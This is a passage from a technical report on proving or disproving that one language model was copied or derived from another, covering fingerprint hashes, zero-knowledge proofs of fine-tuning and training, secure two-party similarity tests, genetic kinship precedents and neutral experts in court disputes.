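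Short hashes can make weakly related models hard to distinguish from unrelated ones. The hash scores reported for pairs of Llama-3.1-8B descendants are all multiples of 1/64, as a 128-bit hash would produce. At that length, the scores of unrelated models have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.09. The pruned descendant scored between 0.08 and 0.16 against its five relatives, so the hash could hardly distinguish it from an unrelated model, even though the cosine similarities were about 0.3. A 512-bit hash, which the paper mentions elsewhere, would halve the standard deviation and separate this model from unrelated ones fairly reliably.

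A setup phase turns the whole computation, from weights to hash, into a system of equations and produces a proving key and a verification key. The owner then uses the proving key to make a proof, which anyone can check with the verification key. Xu and Sheng call these verification schemes "theoretical constructs" and don't report building one.

They expect their proofs to be more compact than those for dog pictures because they don't have to cover an image generator, but the amount of arithmetic suggests otherwise. For 500 prompts of 20 tokens each, a model with seven billion weights performs roughly 50 trillion multiplications to get through the middle layers, along with many non-linear steps. For the dog pictures, the invariant terms take two trillion multiplications, and the encoder's layer sizes imply only about 0.4 trillion more.

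### Proving that a model is close to its base

A developer that holds both a base model and its fine-tuned version can prove descent directly. *ZKPROV* covers the differences between the two but not their size. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, add the condition that the differences are small or simple, and call their protocols succinct model difference proofs.

In their setting, a provider commits to a base model *W*₀. A fine-tuner who has *W*₀ produces a new model *W*\* and commits to it. The verifier sees only the two commitments. For each weight matrix, the fine-tuner proves that the change Δ = *W*\* − *W*₀ belongs to one of these classes:

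- **Norm-bounded.** The norm of Δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most ε.
- **Low-rank.** Δ is a sum of at most *r* simple matrices, each formed by multiplying a column by a row. LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune cheaply, produces changes of this kind.
- **Sparse.** At most *k* entries of Δ differ from zero.

A low-rank difference between two weight matrices is very strong evidence of descent. A 768 by 768 matrix has about 590,000 entries, but a difference of rank 8 can be specified with about 12,000 numbers. Separately trained matrices would practically never have a difference of such low rank. If the proof instead shows that the norm of the difference is at most ε, the strength of the evidence depends on ε. Two unrelated matrices of norm *N* typically differ by about 1.4*N*, while a difference of 0.1*N* corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.995. The parties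 should therefore set ε as a fraction of the matrix's norm.

### The rank check

The rank check turns each matrix into a polynomial in two variables, with the matrix entries as coefficients:

*P*_W(*X*, *Y*) = Σ *W*_ij *X*^i *Y*^j

Here *X* and *Y* are ordinary variables. If Δ has rank at most *r*, its polynomial splits into *r* products, each consisting of a polynomial in *X* and a polynomial in *Y*:

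*P*_Δ(*X*, *Y*) = *f*₁(*X*)*g*₁(*Y*) + … + *f*_r(*X*)*g*_r(*Y*)

The protocol works as follows:

1. The fine-tuner commits to the polynomials of *W*₀ and *W*\* and to all the *f*_k and *g*_k.
2. The verifier picks a random point (*x*, *y*).
3. The fine-tuner reveals the value of every committed polynomial at that point and proves that the values match the commitments.
4. The verifier checks that *P*_W\*(*x*, *y*) − *P*_W₀(*x*, *y*) equals the sum of the products *f*_k(*x*)*g*_k(*y*).

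For example, let Δ be the rank-1 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Its polynomial is 1 + 2*Y* + 2*X* + 4*XY* = (1 + 2*X*)(1 + 2*Y*). At the point (3, 5), both sides equal 77. If the last entry were 5, the rank would be 2 and the left side would be 92, so the check would fail.

A cheating prover could pass the check if the two sides happened to agree at the chosen point. Two different polynomials of degree at most *D* agree at a random point with probability at most *D*/*q*, where *q* is the number of values each coordinate can take. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, *D* is 8,190 and *q* is at least 2²⁵⁶, so the probability is below 2⁻²⁴³.

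The protocol has two practical problems. First, step 3 reveals 2*r* + 2 numbers, most of them weighted sums of secret entries. These are far too few to reconstruct a matrix but enough to confirm a correct guess, so the protocol as described isn't strictly zero-knowledge. Standard masking techniques would fix this. Second, the check is exact, but models store rounded numbers. If an honest developer adds a LoRA change to the base weights and rounds the result to 16 bits, the rounding errors will usually give Δ full rank and the check will fail. To pass, the developer would have to commit to the unrounded sum or keep the LoRA matrices separate.

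For sparse changes, the fine-tuner commits to a list that marks which entries changed, proves that it marks at most *k* entries, and shows that a random weighted sum of all the changes equals the same sum over the marked ones. Both the rank check and the sparse check behaved as the theory predicts in tests by Shang and colleagues. The rank check rejected all 500 rank-16 changes presented as rank 8, and the sparse check rejected all 500 changes that altered 500 entries but were presented as altering 100.

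They also ran the whole system on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, after fine-tuning it with LoRA. They used the rank check for 48 attention matrices, the norm check for 24 feedforward matrices and the sparse check for the token embeddings. The complete proof was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the weight differences. It took 6.2 minutes to make on one processor core and about 10 milliseconds to check. When they lowered the permitted rank from 8 to 4, all the attention matrices correctly failed.

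The prototype only simulates the polynomial commitments, so its timings are a poor guide to those of a secure version, in which committing to a matrix requires slow arithmetic for every entry. The paper also reports changes with norms between 0.3 and 2.9 in the layers that LoRA didn't touch, which is odd because LoRA normally leaves all other weights frozen.

### An error in the norm check

Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight a little, so its changes are neither low-rank nor sparse. Only the norm check covers it. That check measures Δ along random directions:

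1. The protocol generates *m* random vectors *r*_i whose entries are all +1 or −1.
2. For each vector, the fine-tuner computes *z*_i = ⟨*r*_i, Δ⟩, which is the sum of all the entries of Δ with random signs. It commits to *z*_i and proves that it is correct.
3. The fine-tuner proves that no *z*_i is larger in size than the threshold τ = ε√(2 ln(2*m*/δ)), where δ is the permitted probability of error.

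Shang and colleagues use *m* = 40 and δ = 0.005. With these values, their theorem implies that the check rejects any change with a norm above about 1.35ε at least 99.5% of the time. In their experiment, it rejected 498 of 500 changes (99.6%) with a norm of 1.5ε.

The formulas lead to a very different figure. The following calculation is not from the paper:

- 2*m*/δ is 16,000, and its natural logarithm is 9.68, so τ = ε√19.36 = 4.40ε.
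- If a change with norm 1.5ε is spread evenly over millions of weights, each *z*_i is close to normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5ε.
- To exceed τ, a *z*_i must be 2.93 standard deviations from zero, which has a probability of 0.34%.
- The probability that at least one of 40 does so is 1 − 0.99664⁴⁰, or about 12.6%.

The check should therefore have rejected about 63 of the 500 changes. A copyist could avoid rejection entirely by putting the whole change into one weight, because every *z*_i would then be exactly 1.5ε in size. A single-weight change passes at any size up to 4.4ε, while an evenly spread one has to reach about 2.9ε before the check catches it 99.5% of the time.

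The theorem fails because its proof uses a standard inequality that limits how often a random sum is large, when it needs a limit on how often the sum is small. A different threshold in the experiment wouldn't explain the reported result either. A threshold of about 2.3ε would catch 99.6% of the excessive changes, but it would also reject about 16% of honest changes with norm 0.8ε, the size used in the paper's other benchmarks. The paper reports no false rejections in 500 trials.

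Summing the squares of the *z*_i fixes the check, because the expected value of each *z*_i² is the squared norm of Δ, however the change is distributed over the weights. Suppose the threshold for the sum is set so that an evenly spread change of norm ε fails 0.5% of the time. With 40 random vectors, the check then rejects an evenly spread change of norm 1.5ε about 88% of the time and a single-weight change of that size every time. With 83 vectors, it rejects the evenly spread change about 99.5% of the time. Distinguishing 1.1ε from ε with the same reliability takes about 1,500 vectors.

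Even in the repaired version, the fine-tuner shouldn't be able to influence the random signs. The prototype derives its random choices by hashing the earlier messages, which include a commitment containing a random number that the fine-tuner picks. A cheating fine-tuner with a 0.5% chance of passing could keep changing that number until it passed, which would take about 200 attempts on average. If the verifier picks the signs after receiving the commitment, the fine-tuner gets only one attempt.

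It may be simpler to prove the norm exactly. The squared norm is the dot product of Δ with itself, and the sumcheck technique reduces a claim about a sum of millions of terms to a claim about a single value. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) proves matrix products this way. Proving the main products in a single run of a model with over a billion weights took 4 to 6 seconds on a graphics processor. An exact proof would need no random sampling of Δ and would leave no gap between ε and 1.5ε.

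Shang and colleagues compare their norm check with an exact proof in Groth16, an older general-purpose system. They report that Groth16 takes about 11 hours for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, while their check takes 19 seconds. Groth16 is a weak baseline for sums of this kind, and the 19 seconds come from the prototype, so the real advantage is probably much smaller.

Shang and colleagues prove that without some simple structure in the changes, the length of a proof must grow in proportion to the number of weights. This lower bound applies only to proofs that remain secure against a cheat with unlimited computing power. It doesn't apply to the Groth16 proof, which is only 192 bytes long, because Groth16 is secure only against cheats with realistic computing power. The same is true of the commitments in the paper's own protocols. In practice, a proof can be short even if the changes aren't low-rank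 or sparse, though such structure can make it faster to produce.

### Proving a fresh start

To prove that it copied nothing, a respondent needs to show where its weights came from. A low similarity score helps, but disguised copies can also score low, as the rotated copy of Llama-2-7B did on the invariant terms. Failing a closeness check is even weaker evidence, because shuffling the hidden units is enough to make a perfect copy fail.

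A **zero-knowledge proof of training** shows that the prover knows a dataset from which a declared training algorithm produces the committed model. According to the 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Garg and colleagues formulated the idea. Their protocol covered logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and later systems extended it to neural networks.

To show independent origin, the proof must also cover the starting weights. Otherwise a copyist could declare the stolen weights as its starting point, train for one step and give a valid proof of that step. A developer can rule this out by generating the starting weights from a short random seed with a public algorithm and proving that it did so. A copyist can't find a 32-byte seed that the algorithm would expand into billions of stolen weights.

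A proof of this kind would nearly establish independence as Zhu and colleagues define it, with the finished weights resulting from a training run on a separate random draw. If the data stay secret, a copyist could still try to construct training examples that push the weights step by step towards the stolen ones. This may be impractical for a large model, but the proof wouldn't rule it out. A model trained on the claimant's outputs would also pass, which is the correct result because distillation doesn't count as descent.

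The main obstacle is the time needed to generate the proofs. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a system that proves each step of ordinary neural network training. Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per step for an image model with 10 million weights, so proving a run of 360,000 steps would take about ten years.

#### What Verifiable Fine-Tuning certifies

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed by proving only the fine-tuning. The trainer first publishes a hash of a public base model, a hash of the training program and a commitment to the dataset. For each training step, the trainer then proves that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the program. Each proof links the hash of the model before the step to the hash after it. The system then folds all the proofs into a single proof of about 4 to 6 MB.

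The proof covers only the small LoRA matrices, and the rest of the model stays frozen. Each training step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove. The approximations that make this possible raise the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2–3%.

Such a proof certifies that a model descends from a public one, not that it was trained from scratch, but it could still clear a respondent in some disputes. Suppose two companies fine-tuned Llama, and the claimant alleges that the respondent started from the claimant's fine-tuned version. The respondent could prove the whole path from the public Llama weights to its own model, and the claimant's weights would appear nowhere on it. This would be valuable evidence because similarity scores have trouble with models that share a parent.

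However, Akgül and colleagues' proof accepts any update within a set tolerance of the correct value, because real training uses rounded arithmetic. A dishonest trainer could use the full tolerance in the same direction at every step, so over 10,000 steps a weight could drift by up to 10,000 times the tolerance. The paper's guarantee holds only up to these tolerances, and the paper gives no limit on their combined effect. A respondent relying on such a proof should therefore show that the total drift is too small to reach the claimant's model.

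#### What zkLLMPoT certifies

*zkLLMPoT* presents what it calls a proof of training, but the proof does not cover the training process. An auditor first chooses a measure of performance, usually the model's prediction error. The trainer then commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test text, because a trainer who knew the text in advance could tune the model to it. Finally, the trainer runs the model on the text and proves the result.

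The proof certifies how well a committed model performs, regardless of how its owner obtained it. A thief who committed to a stolen model would pass with the same score as its rightful owner. The protocol can also show that a model performs better than an earlier committed version, but not that one came from the other. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of provenance. They also timed the individual operations on synthetic numbers and added up the times, so they haven't demonstrated the performance proof from start to finish on a real model.

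Its design could still improve fingerprint proofs. A proof of a refusal vector has to cover the same kind of model runs, and the examiner could choose the prompts after the respondent commits to its weights. The respondent then couldn't train its model in advance to produce a misleading vector on those specific prompts.

#### Preparing before a dispute

*TeleSparse* (2025) suggests that the victim of a theft could also use a proof of training, by committing to its dataset and showing that it trained the model on those data. A thief with only the weights would find this hard to match. Such a proof would support the claimant's title to its own model, but it would not show what the respondent's model contains.

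Either party has to prepare for a proof of training before anyone makes an accusation. The prover needs the exact data, their order, the random seeds and the state of the optimizer (the program that updates the weights) at every step, or at least enough records to reproduce them. Akgül and colleagues have the trainer commit to the dataset and program before training begins and produce the proofs during training. A company that kept only its finished weights can't later prove that it trained them from scratch, even if it did, so a missing proof shouldn't count as evidence of copying.

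## Joint computation on two secret models

When the claimant and the respondent each hold one secret model, they can compute a similarity score together if each first splits its numbers into random-looking pieces, as the three colleagues did with their salaries. The colleagues only had to add, but the claimant and respondent must also multiply, and then compare the score with the threshold.

### Multiplying two hidden numbers

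Cryptographers call this way of splitting numbers additive secret sharing, and they call the pieces shares. Each party gets one share of every number. The arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so a single share reveals nothing about the original number. On a clock with 100 hours, the owner of the number 3 might draw 58 at random and set the other share to 45, because 58 + 45 = 103, which wraps around to 3. Either share alone could belong to any number from 0 to 99.

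To add two shared numbers, each party adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder because the product of *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y* = *y*₁ + *y*₂ contains the terms *x*₁*y*₂ and *x*₂*y*₁, and neither party knows both factors of either term.

The usual solution is a multiplication triple, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. The parties hold all three in shares before they start. Keller (2020), in *MP-SPDZ*, uses this technique in many of the protocols in his software for secure computation. Suppose that the claimant's weight is *x* = 3, the respondent's is *y* = 3, and the triple is (5, 2, 10). Without the wrap-around, the shares might be:

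| Value | Claimant's share | Respondent's share |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 3 | 7 | −4 |
| *y* = 3 | −1 | 4 |
| *a* = 5 | 2 | 3 |
| *b* = 2 | 6 | −4 |
| *c* = 10 | 1 | 9 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x* and announces the result. The claimant announces 5 and the respondent −7, so both learn that *x* − *a* = −2.
2. They do the same with *y* and *b*. The announcements are −7 and 8, so *y* − *b* = 1.
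3. The product is *xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*), which is 10 − 4 + 5 − 2 = 9.
4. Each party computes its part of this sum from its own shares, and the claimant also adds the last term. The claimant gets 1 − 12 + 2 − 2 = −11 and the respondent gets 9 + 8 + 3 = 20. These are shares of 9.

The parties keep −11 and 20 secret because the claimant could otherwise add them to get 9, divide by its own 3, and learn the respondent's weight. The announcements in the first two steps are safe because *a* and *b* are random. The claimant sees that *y* − *b* = 1, but can't infer anything about *y* without knowing *b*. The parties must use a new triple for every multiplication, because masking two numbers with the same *a* would reveal the difference between them.

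Triples don't depend on the models, so the parties can make them days in advance using slower cryptography, or get them from a dealer. *SecureCROWN*, the protocol in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026), relies on a dealer who sees only public information, such as layer sizes. The dealer must not collude with either party.

### From a dot product to a yes-or-no answer

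For a dot product, the parties multiply matching entries this way and add their shares of the products. For the toy models (3, −1, 2, 0) and (3, −1, 1, 0), they get shares of 12.

Computing the cosine itself would take division and square roots, which are slow on shared numbers. The parties can avoid both. The cosine of *A* and *B* is at least a positive threshold *t* exactly when two conditions hold:

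- *A*·*B* > 0
- (*A*·*B*)² ≥ *t*² × (*A*·*A*) × (*B*·*B*)

The toy models have squared lengths of 14 and 11 and a dot product of 12. At a threshold of 0.5, the answer is yes because the dot product is positive and its square, 144, is well above 0.25 × 14 × 11 = 38.5. The sign must be checked because a dot product of −12 would have the same square. The unrelated model (0, 2, 1, 3) fails the sign check because its dot product with the first model is 0.

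To check the two conditions, the parties convert the shared numbers into shared bits. They compute a shared 1 or 0 for each condition, multiply the two and reveal only the product, so they never see the cosine.

De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) compared 25 protocols in *SoK* and found that those built for ordinary arithmetic were the best at dot products in every setting. Protocols that work on single bits were sometimes faster for comparisons, so some systems switch between the two types. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* describes Chameleon, which uses secret sharing for matrix products and garbled circuits for non-linear steps. In a garbled circuit, one party encrypts a circuit of logic gates and the other evaluates it without seeing the values inside. The cosine test needs only two comparisons however large the models are, so nearly all its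 computation is arithmetic.

### Shrinking the models before comparing them

A dot product of seven billion numbers takes seven billion triples. The parties can avoid most of this work by agreeing on a random projection, which turns each model into a much shorter list called a sketch. To compute one entry of the sketch, each owner adds up all its weights with random plus and minus signs, using the same signs as the other owner.

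For the toy models, four sign patterns give:

| Signs | Sum for (3, −1, 2, 0) | Sum for (3, −1, 1, 0) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| + − + + | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| + + − + | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| + − − + | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The average product is 48/4 = 12, which is the dot product of the two models. The average is exact here because the four patterns cover every case that matters for vectors this short. With long vectors and randomly chosen patterns, it is only approximate. For unrelated models, the typical error in the cosine is 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of patterns, so a sketch of 10,000 numbers gives an error of about 0.01. The error is smaller for closely related models and doesn't depend on the number of weights.

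Each owner computes its sketch alone. For a model with seven billion weights, this takes 70 trillion additions, about as much arithmetic as running the model on 10,000 tokens. The owners can generate the signs from a short shared seed instead of storing them.

*Distributed Supervised Learning using Neural Networks* (2016) uses a shared random projection, with normally distributed numbers instead of signs, to compute dot products without exchanging the original data. But anyone who has a sketch and knows the signs has 10,000 equations about the weights, which is enough to confirm a correct guess. The claimant and respondent should therefore enter their sketches into the joint computation as shares instead of showing them to each other.

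They should also choose the seed only after both have committed to their weights. A copyist who knew the signs in advance could adjust the stolen weights until every entry of the sketch was zero. This requires satisfying 10,000 equations by adjusting seven billion weights, and the smallest sufficient change is about √(10,000/7,000,000,000), or 0.12%, of the length of the weight vector. A change that small would probably not noticeably affect the model's performance. Replacing the sketch with a random, innocent-looking one would take a change of only about 0.17%.

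The exact permutation test of Zhu and colleagues also works on sketches. The claimant sketches its model and 99 shuffled copies, and the parties check whether the original's sketch has the highest dot product with the respondent's. The p-value remains exact because the test allows any measure of similarity, including a noisy one. The test requires a million multiplications and 99 comparisons.

### When the hidden units have a different order

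A sketch preserves the cosine between two lists of weights, even when that cosine is misleading. The reordered copy of the first toy model behaves identically to the original, but their dot product is only 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the test compares 1 with 0.25 × 14 × 14 = 49 and returns "no".

The owners can avoid this problem by sketching the invariant terms instead of the weights. Each owner joins the six tables of its own model into one list of about 100 million numbers and sketches that list. The later steps stay the same.

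An error of 0.01, or one percentage point, makes little difference because descendants and independent models were about 36 points apart in the trials of Zeng and colleagues. But a copyist who defeats the invariant terms by rotating the coordinates would also defeat the sketch.

### Curious parties and cheating parties

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of untrustworthy party. An honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) party follows every step of the protocol but studies everything it receives to learn the other side's secrets. A malicious party also sends false messages to learn more or to change the result.

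The protocol so far protects only against curious parties. A respondent that had copied the first toy model could subtract 12 from its share of the dot product. The shares would then add up to 0, and the test would come back negative. The claimant couldn't detect the change, because the altered share would look as random as the original.

Protocols in the SPDZ family prevent this with message authentication codes. The parties hold shares of a secret key α, which neither of them knows, and for every shared value *x* they also hold shares of a tag α*x*. If α is 7, the dot product 12 has the tag 84. A respondent that changes the 12 to 0 must also lower the tag by 84, an amount it has to guess because it doesn't know α. With a 128-bit key, a guess practically never succeeds. If the value and tag don't match, the honest party stops the protocol.

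The parties must also check the triples. With the false triple (5, 2, 11), the multiplication above would give 10 for 3 × 3 instead of 9. De Viti and colleagues describe a check in which the parties open some randomly chosen triples, verify them and discard them. If those are correct, the rest probably are too.

Keller measured what this protection costs. He timed a dot product of two lists of 100,000 numbers, first on a single computer and then over a simulated slow network with a bandwidth of 100 megabits per second:

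| Whom the protocol protects against | One computer | Slow network | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties, curious | 0.9 s | 29 s | 312 MB |
| All parties but one may cheat (SPDZ) | 67 s | 170 s | 592 MB |
| Three parties, one curious | 0.03 s | 0.9 s | 1.6 MB |
| A minority may cheat | 0.4 s | 14 s | 83 MB |

The cosine test on sketches needs three dot products of 10,000 numbers each, which is 30% of this work. If the time scales in proportion, they would take about 20 seconds on one computer with full protection against cheating. The same test on all seven billion weights would take more than five months. These timings are also old. In *How To Scale Multi-Party Computation*, Keller reports a fourfold speed-up on a simple example.

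The methods in the last two rows of the table need far fewer resources because they assume that most of the parties are honest. Two opponents can't make that assumption, but they can bring in a neutral third party that receives only shares and so wouldn't see either model. If the third party colluded with the respondent, they could reconstruct the claimant's sketch, but not the full weights.

Even full protection doesn't guarantee the parties an answer. A respondent that expects to lose can disconnect, and Keller points out that a two-party protocol can't continue once one side stops communicating. The respondent might even learn the result first and disconnect before the claimant learns it. The parties should therefore agree in advance how an arbitrator will treat a disconnection. A fair rule may be hard to agree on, because sabotage can look like a network failure.

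### Tying the inputs to earlier commitments

The authentication codes protect numbers only after a party has entered them. A respondent could enter a sketch of random numbers, follow every step of the protocol and still get a negative result. So the parties need to check that each sketch comes from the weights its owner committed to earlier.

A zero-knowledge proof can handle part of this. The respondent commits to its sketch and proves that it computed the sketch from the committed weights. The proof only has to cover sums with known signs if the sketch is of the weights themselves, but it must also cover the matrix products if the sketch is of the invariant terms.

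The parties then need to know that the respondent entered this sketch and not another one. Some commitments let their owner reveal a weighted sum of the committed numbers without revealing the numbers. With such a commitment, the check works as follows:

1. The respondent commits to the sketch together with one extra random number, the mask.
2. It enters the sketch and the mask into the joint computation.
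3. The parties draw a random multiplier for each entry of the sketch.
4. The respondent reveals the weighted sum of the committed entries plus the mask, and proves that it is correct.
5. The joint computation reveals the same sum for the numbers that the respondent entered. If the two sums differ, the claimant stops.

For example, suppose the respondent committed to (3, −1, 1, 0) with a mask of 6 but entered (0, 2, 1, 3) with the same mask. With the multipliers 4, 1, 3 and 2, the committed numbers give 12 − 1 + 3 + 0 + 6 = 20, while the entered ones give 0 + 2 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 17. A false entry passes only if the multipliers happen to cancel the differences, which is practically impossible when the parties draw them from 2¹²⁷ numbers. The mask prevents the claimant from learning anything about the sketch. The claimant's own sketch goes through the same check.

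*BioZKFHE* (2026) combines similar elements to identify people by their biometric data. An outside server compares encrypted biometric templates and generates proofs that it did so correctly, and a program on a blockchain records the commitments and withholds the result until the checks are complete. A lineage test could use the same combination, but the claimant and respondent would do the matching themselves.

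### Earlier protocols for private similarity

Nobody appears to have published a protocol in which two parties jointly test whether one secret language model descends from another, though some recent work is closely related. *Training Leaves Traces* assumes that one verifier can see both sets of weights. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* suggests comparing private fingerprints only through proofs, published hashes, or deposit with a trusted third party. *SecureCROWN* runs a two-party computation on a secret neural network, but it checks whether small changes to an input could alter the network's answer, and it protects only against parties who follow the protocol while trying to learn each other's secrets.

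#### Weight similarity during joint training

*Reliability Check via Weight Similarity in Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Edemacu, Jang and Kim, 2021) describes the scheme whose computation is closest to a descent test on two secret models. Several participants train a model together, each on its own data, and a server averages their weights. To exclude participants with poor data, the server compares each participant's weights with those of a trusted participant, the initiator.

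The scheme uses Paillier encryption, which allows anyone to add encrypted numbers and to multiply them by known ones. It works like this:

1. The initiator scales its weight vector to length one, encrypts it and sends it to the server.
2. The server multiplies every entry by the same secret random factor *l* and passes the result on to the participants.
3. Each participant computes the encrypted dot product with its own scaled weights, decrypts it and reports it to the server.
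4. The server divides by *l* to get the cosine, and leaves out participants below the threshold.

Edemacu and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers, with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.7. The scheme helped training converge faster when some participants had noisy data.

The protocol would be unsafe in a dispute. All the participants share the decryption key, so any of them can decrypt the vector it receives in step 2. It can then recover the initiator's scaled weights, except that all the signs might be reversed, even though Edemacu and colleagues argue that the factor *l* hides the weights. The original vector has length one, so the length of the decrypted vector is the size of *l*, and the participant can divide by it. For the first toy model and *l* = 10, it would decrypt (8.02, −2.67, 5.35, 0) and divide by the vector's length, 10. The participants also report their own scores,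 so one that knows *l* can claim any similarity it likes.

A safer version gives the key only to the claimant. The respondent computes the encrypted dot product, subtracts a random number *r* and sends back the result. The claimant decrypts *A*·*B* − *r* and the respondent keeps *r*, so they each hold a share of the dot product and can continue with the cosine test. This protects both sides if they follow the protocol.

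*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a search protocol that also computes encrypted dot products. No site can decrypt a score alone, but whoever receives the results sees every candidate's score, and repeated queries may reveal much more. This is a reason to release only a yes or no and to limit the number of runs.

*Semi-Private Computation of Data Similarity with Applications to Data Valuation and Pricing* (Christensen, Pandey and Popovski, 2022) presents two-party protocols for computing the correlation between private data sets, which is their cosine similarity after each party subtracts its average. The computation and communication required grow only in proportion to the number of data points. The protocols were designed for pricing data, since a data set is worth less to a buyer who already has a similar one.

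#### Counting what two sets have in common

*EsPRESSo* (Blundo, De Cristofaro and Gasti, 2011) describes how two parties, Alice and Bob, can measure the similarity of private sets, such as the three-letter sequences in two documents. It uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. Alice disguises her items with a secret exponent and sends them to Bob. Bob applies his own exponent to them, shuffles them and returns them with disguised versions of his items. Alice then removes her exponent and counts the matches, but she can't tell which items matched because Bob shuffled hers.

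For two sets of 1,000 items, this took 0.23 seconds, compared with 0.018 seconds without privacy. A faster version compares random samples of the sets. With 400 samples, it took 0.09 seconds and had an expected error of about 5%. Both versions assume that the parties follow the protocol. The timings are for 1,024-bit numbers, which are too short by current standards.

Two owners could use exact matching to compare their hashed refusal vectors without publishing the hashes. A 512-bit hash becomes a set of 512 items such as "bit 17 is 1", and the number of matches gives the similarity score. Exact matching doesn't work on raw weights because fine-tuning changes nearly all of them a little, so the two sets would have almost nothing in common.

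#### Aligning human fingerprints

Secure matching of human fingerprints poses a problem similar to that of reordered hidden units. Two prints of the same finger rarely have the same position and angle, so a program must align them before comparing them. *Secure Fingerprint Alignment and Matching* (Bayatbabolghani, Blanton and colleagues, 2017) found that nearly all earlier secure protocols skipped alignment, possibly because it takes so much computation.

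They designed three protocols that include it. The simplest pairs each landmark in one print with each landmark in the other. For each pair, it shifts and rotates the second print to fit, then counts the matching landmarks. Another improves the alignment in rounds and always runs the maximum number, because stopping early would reveal something about the prints.

The third protocol, which has been implemented, first converts each print into a table of fixed size that makes rotation easy to handle. There are 31 possible rotations, but the protocol computes only eight scores. It tries four widely spaced rotations, then two near the best one, and then two more. The parties must not learn which rotation won at each stage, so they look up the next candidates at a secret position in a list.

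Trying every alignment is impossible for a language model because 11,008 hidden units have too many possible orders. Optimal matching avoids this but is slow under secure computation. The fixed-size table is a better guide for lineage tests because, like the invariant terms, it moves most of the difficulty into a step that each owner can do alone.

### Private kinship tests

Genetic kinship tests are the closest working precedent for a private lineage test. Two people, or the holders of two databases, want to find out whether their genomes share recent ancestry without disclosing them. Researchers have worked on this problem for more than a decade.

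*Systematizing Genome Privacy Research* (2017) describes the early designs, including a 2011 paternity test in which two people simulate on a computer how laboratory enzymes would cut their genomes into fragments, then compare the fragments using a private set protocol. In *Privacy preserving protocol for detecting genetic relatives using rare variants*, Hormozdiari, Joo and colleagues (2014) added rare variants to the common ones that earlier methods used, which allowed them to detect much more distant relatives.

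*Secure Comparisons of Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms Using Secure Multiparty Computation* is nearly a template for the test described here. It uses Keller's software to compute the Jaccard similarity of two people's genetic variants, under several assumptions about cheating. Comparing 4,763 well-chosen positions, rather than whole genomes, is enough to identify family relationships, much as a short fingerprint can replace billions of weights when comparing models.

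The largest demonstration is SF-Relate, the system in *Secure discovery of genetic relatives across large-scale and distributed genomic data sets*. Two parties together held the genomes of 200,000 people, giving up to ten billion possible pairs. Each party first sorted its own people into buckets with a hash function that tends to put relatives together. The parties then computed relatedness under encryption and found 97% of relatives up to the third degree (such as first cousins) within 15 hours. Two companies with many models each could narrow down their comparisons in the same way.

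Geneticists have also tried random projection to protect genotypes. According to *Searching across-cohort relatives in 54,092 GWAS samples via encrypted genotype regression*, they first used one-way hashes, then multiplied genotypes by random matrices, and more recently used homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data.

Many of these protocols assume that everyone follows the rules. *iDASH secure genome analysis competition 2018* describes a task in which teams find DNA segments shared by a private genome and a private database, with both sides assumed to be honest but curious. *Privately computing set-maximal matches in genomic data* makes the same assumption. This assumption is reasonable for hospitals that want to do research together, but not for a company accused of theft.

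Genomes are also easier to compare than models. Geneticists number the positions in every human genome against a common reference, so both parties know which entries to compare. A person can't rearrange their DNA to hide a relative, but someone who copies a model can rearrange its weights to hide the source. The cryptography used in kinship testing is therefore easier to adapt to models than the similarity measures are.

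## Neutral parties and sealed hardware that hold both models

Zhu and colleagues' double-matching test has the best record of detecting disguised copies, but it is poorly suited to joint computation. It becomes practical if one computer holds both models.

The claimant and respondent can arrange this by giving their weights to a neutral expert, or by sending them encrypted to an enclave. If they want to hand over less, they can deposit fingerprints with an escrow agent, who keeps them for use in a dispute. Each arrangement depends on trust in someone:

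| Arrangement | Trusted for secrecy | Trusted for a correct verdict | If that trust fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who receives both sets of weights | The expert, the expert's staff and the security of the site | The expert | A thief gets two complete models, or the parties get a wrong verdict that they can't check |
| Escrow that receives only fingerprints | The escrow agent | The agent, and each owner who computes a fingerprint | A thief gets two fingerprints, or a copyist deposits a false one and escapes |
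| Enclave that receives encrypted weights | The chip maker and the company that hosts the machine | The same two, and the authors of the comparison program, which both parties can inspect | A thief gets two complete models, or a forged attestation supports a false verdict |

### A neutral expert

Courts already use neutral experts to compare software. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which a US appeals court decided in 1992, the trial judge appointed Randall Davis, an MIT computer scientist, to help compare two companies' programs. A programmer had copied about 30% of one version of Altai's program from Computer Associates' code, and Altai later had other programmers rewrite those parts. The courts held Altai liable for the copied version but found that the rewritten one didn't infringe copyright.

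More often, each side hires its own experts, and a protective order limits what they may do. Under the model order that the federal court for Northern California uses for highly sensitive cases, the owner shows its source code on a secured computer in a secured room without internet access. The other side's experts may ask for printouts of limited portions but may not copy the code onto a device.

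A lineage test could take place in the same kind of room. An expert would learn nothing from reading weights on a screen, so the room would need a computer powerful enough to run the comparison. A leak would also do more harm, because a copied weight file contains the whole model, while a few printed pages contain only a small part of a program. No court order can retrieve the file once it has spread.

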